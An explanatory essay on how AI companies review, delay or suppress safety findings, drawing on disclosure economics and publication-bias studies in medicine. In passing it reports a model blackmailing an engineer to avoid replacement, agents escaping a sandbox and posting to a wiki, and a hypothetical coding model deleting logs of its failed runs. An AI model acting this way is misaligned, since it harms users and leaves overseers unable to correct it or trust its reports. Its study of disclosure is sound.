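# When internal review at AI companies delays safety findings: ordinary process or suppression

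## How a safety finding gets from a researcher to the public

Companies that build large AI models, among them OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), test those models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Their employees are therefore usually the first to learn how a new model can go wrong. Before they can tell anyone outside the company, managers, security staff, lawyers and press officers check what they have written, which takes time. Companies describe these checks as ordinary care, while critics, some of them former employees, say they are also used to bury unwelcome results. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which description fits a given delay.

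A warning is most useful before the decision it bears on. A hospital choosing an AI system for its patient records can act on a bad test result if it hears of it before signing a contract. If it hears afterwards, it has already committed to the system. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* published preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI had published the preliminary evidence, people who defend such systems could start preparing before the finding was confirmed.

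### What counts as a safety finding

A safety finding is any result, measurement or incident that bears on whether an AI system can cause harm, however it is recorded.

Some findings are research papers. OpenAI has published work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. (Misalignment means a model acting against what its developers or users intended.) Other findings are test results. Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and gave it e-mails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the engineer (Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*).

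An incident is an event that happens outside a planned test. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). A risk report is a developer's written argument about the dangers its models pose. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released one on the chance that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work from within. Anthropic called it the "external-facing version", which implies that a fuller internal version exists.

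How a company classifies a safety finding can affect how quickly it discloses it. When OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI followed a standard playbook for security breaches. It treated the wiki episode as another instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and it had no set timeline for disclosing those. Reuters alleged, in a report relayed by The Next Web, that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with Hugging Face. A spokesperson responded that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI also conceded that the field needed rules for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

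### One invented finding, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds that a new coding model, when left alone with a long task, deletes the log entries of its failed attempts in about 3% of runs. An older version that is already on sale does the same. The company plans to launch the new model in five weeks. AI companies do not publish a full account of what happens next, and the order of the stages surely varies, so this example is a composite.

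The researcher writes a draft with the counts, the method and some transcripts. Her team lead asks whether the effect is real, including whether it persists when the task is reworded and whether the test itself could have provoked it. The lead also asks whether polishing the paper is worth several weeks that could go to other work. A lead can stop a paper without rejecting it, by giving its author something more urgent to do. This is probably the most common way for a result to stay unpublished, and usually the least likely to be ill-intentioned.

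The finding then goes through a security review and a trade-secret review, which people tend to treat as one check. The security reviewer checks whether an outsider could learn from the transcripts how to trigger the behaviour or get round the monitoring. If somebody can fix the flaw, the reviewer may ask for coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix it and publishing later, usually by a fixed date. The trade-secret reviewer reads the same pages for hints about how the company trains its models. Companies have the same worry about what outside evaluators might reveal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators can publish. Both reviewers mostly ask for cuts, but when the dangerous detail is the whole finding, cutting it has the same effect as refusing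 publication.

The lawyers then check the draft against third-party contracts, export controls and national security restrictions, and look for private data. They will also notice the sentence about the version already on sale, because a plaintiff or a regulator could quote it. Lawyers can formally only advise, but few managers will want to publish against written legal advice, so it can work as a veto.

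Communications staff consider what headlines a finding could produce, and their fear of bad press has some basis. Anthropic drew heavy criticism online after it published the blackmail test, including from people who said the results made them distrust the model and the company. Goldman thought other firms would probably respond by disclosing less. A press officer can help readers by asking for more context around the number, but she can also protect the company by asking to delay publication until a quieter week.

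Last, a safety committee uses the finding to judge whether the new model should launch and with what safeguards. The committee can order more tests or recommend postponing the launch. If it is satisfied, the company releases the model and may publish a paragraph about deleted logs with it. Even if nobody along the way says no, a week at each of these five stages uses up the five weeks before launch.

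### Who decides

At OpenAI the committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments. It recommends safeguards, which company leadership can approve or reject under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI handles incidents separately. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes an internal response plan under which staff assess an incident's severity, investigate it, and determine whether any law requires a report. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to that framework, so lawyers influence the rules as well as individual cases.

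Parts of this arrangement were changing during 2026. In August OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to an update to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

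Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for its weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive both the report and the criticism. They approve the report and decide on the deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, learn of these decisions afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on its models adding little to the risk that other developers already impose.

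The people who decide whether to release a model also decide whether the report on its dangers is good enough. Anthropic partly addresses this by sending the internal criticism to the board and the Trust along with the report, since written objections that reach directors are hard to overlook. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review.

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind submits its plan for handling a model that nears a danger threshold for approval by bodies such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council.

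All of these bodies rule on models, but none of the three companies has specified in these frameworks who may block a research paper, on what grounds, or how long the decision may take.

The closest thing to a set process for making safety findings public is OpenAI's, which covers only incidents. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (OpenAI, September 2026) set out how the company would disclose them, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described the mechanics. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. If they declare it ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises a public report within six business days, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, mostly those involving other companies, take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no limit for them. OpenAI may publish an early notice, but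 legal, security and responsible-disclosure duties can delay the details. Employees whom the reviewers overrule can take the matter to senior leadership.

OpenAI published six cases along with the new process. The earliest dated from the previous October, about eleven months earlier. OpenAI said it had observed all six in the last six months, so it may not have noticed the October case until months later. The length of a delay depends on whether the count starts when the behaviour occurs or when the company learns of it.

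### System cards and risk reports

Most test results reach the public through two kinds of document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports a model's safety tests and normally comes out when the model launches. OpenAI also keeps a fuller Model Report on each model that its governance framework covers.

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskier of those it uses only internally, as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses a significantly greater risk of serious misalignment or of automating AI research than any model it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, it can take a long time to decide without breaking the promise. *Anthropic's RSP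 v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but added that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

The difference matters for the invented finding. Deleted logs in the new model have an obvious place in its system card. The same fault in the older model has no launch to go with. Under a policy like Anthropic's it could wait for the next Risk Report. Under one like OpenAI's, the company checks every six months whether the Model Report of a most capable model needs updating, and considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A week or so into its review, the invented company would qualify. (For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI does promise an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk.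 Whether three runs in a hundred would do that is a matter of judgement, and the judgement is the company's.)

### Three sources of delay

In governance review, managers, committees, or security and communications staff decide whether to approve a finding or its publication. This causes delay when findings wait in queues, researchers repeat experiments, or reviewers request cuts.

Legal retention means holding back a finding on a lawyer's advice or authority. A lawyer may insist on approving every draft, or may have staff mark a document as privileged. Privilege lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers from a legal opponent. In American law, it covers the communication but not the underlying facts, so the company could still publish the three-in-a-hundred figure.

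Legal retention is easy to confuse with a litigation hold. When a company expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it must preserve documents that could serve as evidence, and its lawyers tell staff to delete nothing. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 American states demanded that evidence be kept, The Next Web reported. A litigation hold does not by itself forbid anyone to disclose the records. Legal retention begins when a lawyer advises staff not to discuss the matter outside the company, as the lawyer who sends out the hold may well do.

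Deployment sequencing means timing the disclosure of a finding around a product's launch, so that the finding comes out with the product, after it, or never. A decent argument for this is that readers can interpret a test result better when they can see which model it describes and what safeguards come with it. The argument weakens when the company already uses the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring, and a finding from that stage can matter months before any launch.

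The same person can cause more than one kind of delay. A press officer who takes three days to correct a misleading sentence is doing governance review, but if she then asks to hold the paper until launch day, that delay is deployment sequencing. Whether either delay amounts to suppression depends largely on whether the company would have held a favorable finding for as long.

### Where a finding can end up

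The company may publish the finding in full, as Anthropic seems to have done with the blackmail test in a 120-page system card, or it may redact parts of it. Anthropic says it may remove passages from its Risk Reports for reasons such as legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and that this list is not complete. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees are to see the full text, so many people who know what is missing could criticize the public version.

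A company may also publish a finding late. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in spring 2025, so the first users chose it without that information.

Companies can also disclose findings privately. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities within set deadlines, and the public need not be told. They can also share findings with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member companies have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but they have not published the full text, so it is hard for outsiders to know what a member must share or how often any of them do. A private channel is clearly better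 than a public one for sharing the details of an attack. In the case of the deleted logs, it would let rival developers check their own models within days, but customers running the older version would learn nothing.

Some findings are never published. These are the hardest to study, because outsiders learn of them only through a leak, a lawsuit or an outside auditor. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and did not need one. The tests may have turned up nothing worth reporting, but without a card outsiders had no way to check.

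## When a delay counts as suppression: definitions and models

When people accuse an AI company of suppressing a safety finding, some mean that somebody wanted to hide it. Others mean that the public lacked it when it mattered, or that the company had no proper way of deciding whether to delay it.

### Intent, effect and procedure

A definition of suppression based on intent covers only delays that somebody chose in order to keep a finding from people who would act on it. This is probably what most people mean by the word, but it leaves out findings that disappear without anybody wanting them to. In the invented example of the deleted logs, the team lead thinks the finding a bit dull and gives its author other work, the security reviewer is on holiday, and the lawyer waits nine days for an answer to a fair question about the older version. Customers running that version never hear about the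 finding. If the lead finds bad results dull even slightly more often than good ones, the company ends up with a flattering record that nobody planned. Intent is also hard to prove, because outsiders seldom see the emails in which people give their real reasons.

Defining suppression by its effect avoids having to guess at motives, but it counts some justified delays as suppression. Under this definition, a delay is suppression if the people who needed the finding did not have it when they made their decision. Suppose the researcher also discovers that one odd sentence in a prompt switches off the model's monitoring. The company takes six weeks to fix this before publishing, and during those weeks a hospital signs a contract. The hospital decided without the finding, but publishing on the first day would have given the sentence to anyone who wanted to attack the hospital's system.

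Under a procedural definition, whether a delay counts as suppression depends on how the company made the decision: whether the delay had a deadline, whether anyone recorded a reason, and whether the person deciding had something to lose. An auditor with access to the files could check all this in an afternoon. But a company can meet all three criteria and still suppress unwelcome findings. For example, it could have a 90-day limit, a form for recording the reason, and a committee whose members own no shares, yet clear welcome results in ten days and unwelcome ones in 89. Any unwelcome result from the last two months of testing would then miss the launch. A company can also fail all three criteria without suppressing anything. A five-person start-up might have no deadline, no written reason and a founder with a strong conflict of interest, even though the founder tells every customer about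 a bad result within hours of reading it.

A workable definition takes something from each of these. Suppression is withholding a finding, or delaying it until it can no longer affect people's decisions, without a reason that would apply equally to a welcome result. The comparison with a welcome result replaces the test of intent and is easier to check, because a company's handling of good news leaves a dated record. Procedure then serves as evidence of whether a delay meets the definition.

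### Testing a particular delay

The most informative question is whether a welcome result would have waited as long. For the comparison to be fair, both results must need similar review. A clean test result contains nothing an attacker could use, so a security reviewer can reasonably approve it in a day. A paper about a successful attack should instead be compared with a paper about a successful defence that has to print the same attack to explain how the defence works. Surprising results also deserve more checking, so a shockingly bad result should be compared with a shockingly good one. For a single finding, the answer will be partly a guess. With a few years of submission and approval dates, anyone could calculate the difference in delay between welcome and unwelcome results, as medical researchers have done for clinical trials, where they call it time-lag bias.

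An end date matters even if it doesn't shorten the delay, because when it arrives someone has to publish the finding or explain why not. Without a date, a finding can stay buried without anyone deciding to bury it, because each week people decide only to wait another week. One extension for a late software fix is acceptable, but if the company keeps moving the date, nobody ever has to publish or explain.

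The company should also have written down its reason at the time, in words specific enough that someone could check it and find it wrong, such as "waiting for the supplier's fix, due 3 May" rather than "sensitive". A reason first given after a journalist has called is much less convincing.

Who decides whether to delay a finding, and what they could lose, also matters. An executive with shares, or a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, may lose money if the finding comes out early. This conflict of interest does not make the decision wrong, and people with no stake in a model often know too little about it to judge. But it is a reason to want more evidence of other kinds before trusting the decision.

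A company can keep a finding from the public and still warn the people at risk. It could send customers running the older coding model a two-line notice, without transcripts or method, advising them to keep their own copy of the logs. If they do, waiting another month for the paper would do them little harm. This only works when the company knows who is at risk. It has its customers' addresses but no way to write to every patient whose records are in a hospital's database.

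The last test is whether the finding came out after the decision it could have informed. If a 45-day review begins 30 days before a product launch, it ends 15 days after launch, and everyone who signed up in the first two weeks chose without the finding. If the same review begins 60 days before launch, it ends 15 days before, and those customers can consider the finding before signing up. A review that takes *r* days and begins *b* days before a decision ends *r* − *b* days too late if *r* is greater than *b*. A company that knows *r* can start the review sooner or move the launch. When a company attributes a late finding to a 45-day review, it is therefore useful to ask why the review began only 30 days before launch.

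The decision to count from is not always obvious. If the company's own engineers started using the model 90 days before launch, the review that looked harmless finished 75 days too late for them. Customers with the older version decide each day whether to keep running it.

If a welcome result would have come out sooner and the decision the finding could have informed has already been made, the delay is suppression regardless of the other tests, even if the paperwork is in order. The end date, the written reason, the decider's interests and the private warnings matter mainly because outsiders can rarely see how the company would have treated a welcome result, and have to infer it.

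### Why silence should look like bad news

Since about 1980, economists have studied a closely related question, which is what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds information. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. On Grossman's assumptions, a law compelling disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

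The same reasoning works for safety findings. Suppose they fall on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best), with every value equally likely. If no lab published anything, readers would assume the average, 0.5. Any lab with a better finding would gain by publishing it. Once those labs have published, a silent lab must have a finding between 0 and 0.5, so readers assume 0.25. The labs above 0.25 then want to publish too, and so on down to the bottom of the scale. Economists call this unravelling.

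In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledged that this requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". No outsider can verify that statement when an AI lab makes it.

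He also worked out a variant that fits launch announcements fairly well. If the buyer can take in only some of the data, there is an equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) where the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces. A lab that ran 200 tests and has room for ten in its announcement is in roughly the same position, so a reader should assume that the other 190 came out no better than the worst of the ten.

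### When publishing costs something

Labs do not publish everything, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure costs nothing. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith gives his Stanford students a simple version, in which a firm publishes only if its result exceeds what readers would infer from silence by at least the cost of publishing, *c*. If labs stay silent when their results fall below some threshold *T* on the 0-to-1 scale, readers assume that a silent lab's result is *T*/2. The threshold must then satisfy *T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, a lab withholds every result below 0.2, and once the cost reaches 0.5, it publishes nothing.

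In this model, publishing costs the same for every result, but only bad results go unpublished because only good ones bring in enough to cover the cost. A company can truthfully give a neutral-sounding reason for holding back a paper, such as the weeks of staff time it takes, and still produce a slanted record. The comparison with a welcome result must therefore rest on how the company actually treats welcome results, not on whether its stated reason could apply to them.

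Smith mentions a common criticism that the cost would depend on the news. For AI labs it surely does. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab whose warning to defenders about a dangerous capability also hints to a rival how far the lab's research has got. The rival may then make its next investment sooner. More advanced labs lose more when this happens, so they withhold reports more often. If that is right, the labs that learn of new dangers first also have the most reason to keep quiet about them. Ding does not conclude that they should, since voluntary warnings lower the expected accident risk even though they spur the rival on, provided the lab's only reward for warning is a smaller chance of an accident, which benefits everyone else too.

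### When nobody knows whether there is anything to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold even information that does not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether the managers have any information. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, restates the assumptions in terms of a seller. The seller has received information with probability *p*, cannot prove having received none, and discloses only what is true. A seller with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

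The 0-to-1 scale makes this easy to work through. Let *x* be the value below which a lab stays silent. With probability 1 − *p* the lab has no finding, and the best guess about its model is the average, ½. With probability *p*·*x* it has a finding and is hiding it, and the best guess is *x*/2. Readers cannot tell which, so they take the weighted average of the two guesses. A lab whose finding is exactly *x* should be indifferent between publishing and silence, so that average has to equal *x*:

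*x* = [(1 − *p*)·½ + *p*·*x*·(*x*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*·*x*]

Multiplying out gives:

*p*·*x*² + 2(1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*) = 0

| Chance that the lab holds a finding (*p*) | It stays silent below (*x*) | Share of silent labs that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Suppose the deleted logs rate 0.3, which is bad but not dreadful. If readers think there is a 50% chance that the lab has a finding, they will rate a silent lab at 0.41, so the lab does better by keeping quiet. If they think the chance is 90%, they will rate a silent lab at only 0.24, so the lab does better by publishing. The finding is the same in both cases, and the better choice changes only because readers have different beliefs about whether the lab has one.

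An unannounced review therefore protects a company however good or bad the review is, because outsiders who don't know about it take silence to mean that there is no result yet. If the company announces that it has run a test and will report by a certain day, *p* is 1 on that day, and silence looks as bad as it does in Grossman's model. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found the same tendency in a model of investors bidding for a firm. The firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information.

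Smith also shows that when news is normally distributed, its average quality does not affect the chance of disclosure. A lab whose models usually test badly therefore hides the same share of its findings as one whose models usually test well, if readers know each lab's usual results.

Outside events can also prompt a company to disclose a finding. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) presents a version of the model in which investors sometimes learn bad news from another source. Managers who had kept quiet then disclose what they know to show that things are not as bad as investors fear, which reveals that they had been withholding it. A lab that answers a leak within days by publishing a milder internal result likewise reveals that it already had the result.

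In Dye's 2015 draft, higher damages for withholding information lead to less disclosure over a wide range of cases. A seller caught withholding pays damages in proportion to what the buyer overpaid. As long as the chance of getting caught times the damages multiplier is below 1, the penalty reduces the profit from silence but doesn't eliminate it. Buyers who expect compensation will also pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more attractive.

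### Why lateness may go unpunished

In the model in *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012), a firm can benefit from publishing late, though one might hope that readers would mistrust it for the delay. The model has two periods and two possible pieces of news about a firm. The manager may learn either piece in either period and may publish it then or later, and investors never see when she learned it. If two managers have published the same single piece by the end, one in the first period and one in the second, investors value the late manager's firm at least as highly, and sometimes more highly.

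The explanation is what investors infer about the piece that neither manager has published. If the late manager had known it in the first period and it had been middling, she would have published it then, because publishing middling news is better for her than staying silent. She did not, so investors can rule out the middling values. Those values are lower than what investors would otherwise expect, so ruling them out raises their estimate of the missing piece.

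The result depends on investors not knowing when the company learned of each finding. If the company had to state those dates, investors would have much less to guess about, which is a good argument for printing the date of discovery next to the date of publication.

### Where AI labs depart from the models

These models assume that readers suspect a lab may be withholding findings and reason well about probability, but many real readers have never considered that possibility. If they assign a silent lab the average value, 0.5, the lab gains by hiding every finding in the worse half of the scale, whatever the true value of *p*.

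In the models, moreover, buyers punish silence by offering a lower price. A patient whose records leak because of a flaw in somebody else's software buys nothing from the lab, so they can't penalize it for keeping quiet. The basic models also include no harm to anyone while a seller waits, whereas an open security flaw can do damage every day.

Dye treats *p* as fixed, but a lab largely determines it by how hard it looks for problems. This is perhaps the most serious objection to strict disclosure rules, because if a lab must disclose every bad finding at once, the easiest way to have none is to run fewer tests. Rules that require a lab to publish its findings probably need companion rules that require testing.

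An alarming safety finding can also be good publicity for a company, as when it shows that a model can break into well-protected systems. With its early warning about Astra, OpenAI told potential customers as well as defenders that the model was powerful. An early warning of this kind is only weak evidence that a company would be as quick to disclose something that makes no one look good, such as deleted logs.

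Smith notes, however, that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. Both motives exist at AI companies, and many researchers there presumably also care about safety for its own sake.

### The case for waiting

MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests AI systems, treated each disclosure decision for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) as irreversible, because a published result cannot be made secret again. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.) MLCommons judged its materials by the worst harm they could realistically do, rather than the harm expected in a typical case.

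The clearest reason to wait is that the finding may be wrong. If the researcher saw deleted logs in 3 of 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If she sees them in 30 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 4.3%. A faulty script, rather than the model, may also have deleted the entries. A false alarm could push the hospital towards a worse product whose maker never ran the test, and people would take the next warning less seriously. But another 900 runs take a definite amount of time, so this reason justifies only a delay of that length.

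Dangerous detail is a stronger reason for delay, because publication would harm people who had no say in it. A table showing which attacks work on which systems helps attackers more than buyers. Privacy is a similarly strong reason when the evidence includes real users' conversations. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason than critics usually admit, because if every report of a fault revealed how the company trains its models, the company would soon look for fewer faults.

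Companies can also argue that a careful lab that is open about its findings may lose customers to a careless one, and they can point to the abuse Anthropic took over its blackmail test. This is a strong argument for rules that bind every lab, but it doesn't justify holding back a particular finding, because it applies only to findings that would bring bad publicity.

### Removing a detail and hiding a finding

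Nearly all the good reasons for delaying a finding are reasons to remove part of it. MLCommons withholds each system's results for particular hazards and attacks, but it publishes an overall grade for every system, so buyers can still see which ones did badly. It plans to make an exception in future releases by publishing each system's results on child sexual exploitation, with margins of error, after child-safety experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

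The invented company could similarly cut the transcripts to protect users, and the description of the training to protect its methods, and still publish a sentence saying that the model deletes log entries in about 3% of runs. Lacking the staff time to write a polished paper would hardly excuse it from writing that sentence.

Hiding the existence of a finding requires a stronger reason than hiding its details. If a component is small and its flaw is still unfixed, an attacker may need only to hear that the flaw exists. If an incident involved one identifiable person, any notice of it may expose them. Disclosing an unconfirmed suspicion about a named product can do most of the damage of a false alarm. The first reason lasts only until the fix is released, the second until the company can include the incident in a larger count, and the third until the extra runs to check the suspicion are done.

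The fear of tipping off rivals is harder to deal with because it may last until the rival has caught up. Ding found that adding a narrower confidential channel to public warnings can sharply reduce how often a warning sets off pursuit by rivals, so a lab with this worry can still warn defenders in private. An easy way to test whether the worry is sincere is to check whether the company has already boasted of the same model's abilities, since it would then have little progress left to conceal.

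*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, also limits what a company may redact. Its limits resemble those suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The proposal also considers an exit clause that would let the company block publication of the findings altogether, provided it still disclosed the purpose and dates of the assessment.

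In Dye's terms, that condition brings *p* close to 1. Readers would know that someone had investigated and that the company had chosen not to share the findings. A company could do the same for its own tests by announcing each one beforehand, with a date for the results. The announcement would reveal nothing about the result to attackers or rivals, because the company would make it before knowing the result.

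## What medicine and software security have measured

Researchers can compare delays for good and bad results only if they know when each was found, and AI companies rarely publish those dates. Drug trials are better documented. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to win approval. As *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains, a trial with disappointing results therefore stays on file even if no journal publishes it. Researchers can compare the FDA's records with the journals and count the unpublished trials.

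Software security records instead show when someone reported a flaw and when the software's maker fixed it. They provide a fair amount of evidence about deadlines but little about hidden results.

### Trials that came out late or never

The best-known measurement of time-lag bias, the extra wait for unwelcome results, is John Ioannidis's 1998 study of 109 trials run by HIV research groups that the US National Institutes of Health sponsored. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* reports that researchers submitted positive trials to a journal a median of 1 year after finishing them, and negative trials after 1.6 years. Publication then took another 0.8 years for positive trials and 1.1 years for negative ones.

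About two thirds of the extra delay therefore arose before any journal had seen the paper, so editors were probably not the main cause. *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication* also suggests this, since it found that negative trials were published less often and later, but in journals of similar standing. Ioannidis's figures cannot show why the researchers were slow. Public money paid for the trials, so a sponsor worried about sales is not an obvious explanation. The researchers may have found negative results dull and worked on something else first, as the team lead did in the invented example.

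Not every study finds the lag. The same review cites one study with a much larger gap (a median of 4.8 years against 8.0) and another, of 53 trials, with none. Among 339 Swedish studies of social programmes, those with significant findings took 60.8 months from start to publication, compared with 69.6 months for the others. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research* reports this as no significant difference, presumably using a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, since the p-value was 0.021. Because even a nine-month gap across 339 studies is open to argument, a dozen dated findings from one AI lab would be very weak evidence about delays there.

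Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) looked at results that never appeared. They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and searched the journals for each one. *Reporting bias in medical research* and *Effectiveness of antidepressants* both summarise what they found:

| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published | Published as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
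| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |
| All | 74 | 51 | 48 |

According to the journals, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found 32 without an article of their own, but 23 of those had been included in papers that combined several trials. Only 12% of the combined papers examined the original question, whether the drug beat a placebo. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 of them. A company could truthfully say that it had published such a trial, even though readers could not find out that it had failed. An AI lab that averages a bad test result into a composite safety score obscures it in much the same way.

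Turner's comparison is better evidence of motive than Ioannidis's, because the companies had already analysed these trials for the regulator and could hardly claim that the results were not ready. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* later extended the sample to 105 trials and found ten negative ones that were published as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Someone had to decide to make those changes, but the files do not record who it was or whether that person believed the secondary outcome was the better measure.

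Publication of negative trials seems to have improved since then. Subtracting Turner's 74 trials from the 105 leaves 31 newer ones. Of the 16 newer trials that were negative, 11 reached a journal, compared with 14 of the 36 older negative trials. The sample is small, and the comparison cannot show what caused the change.

### The right to stop a paper, and its use

Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) obtained the protocols (the plans that researchers write before a trial begins) of 44 industry-sponsored trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* reports that 91% of the protocols limited the researchers' right to publish, and that none of the resulting papers mentioned these limits. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* found such limits in 93% of a second sample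 of 44 trials, from 2004, and found that nobody had told the patients about them.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia* covered 456 protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada, and in 86% of them the sponsor could veto the paper or at least review it. That figure combines two different rights, and a right to review a draft is much weaker than a right to block it. The paper also cites a survey in which about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would refuse a contract that let a sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish. Different countries and different questions may explain some of the contrast. Some of it is probably because signed contracts often differ from stated policies.

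A protocol is written before the results are known, so a clause in it cannot be a reaction to bad news. The clause also doesn't show that a sponsor ever used its right. A company might insist on a veto in every contract to protect its patents and never block a paper. But researchers know about the clause when they decide whether an awkward result is worth trying to publish, and a count of blocked papers would miss any effect on that decision.

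*He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers about their trials on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking and substance use. Of the 208 researchers approached, 104 replied, according to the commentary *Pandora's Box*. About 18% described at least one attempt by a funder to suppress findings from their trial. The most common kind, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable. Many of these funders were government bodies and charities that had policies to defend rather than products to sell.

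This is the only one of the four studies whose researchers asked about motive directly, and they heard from only one side. A funder who called a draft premature may have been right, and people with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. But McCrabb and colleagues drew their sample from published papers, so it could not include trials whose results a funder had blocked entirely. The true rate could be higher or lower than 18%.

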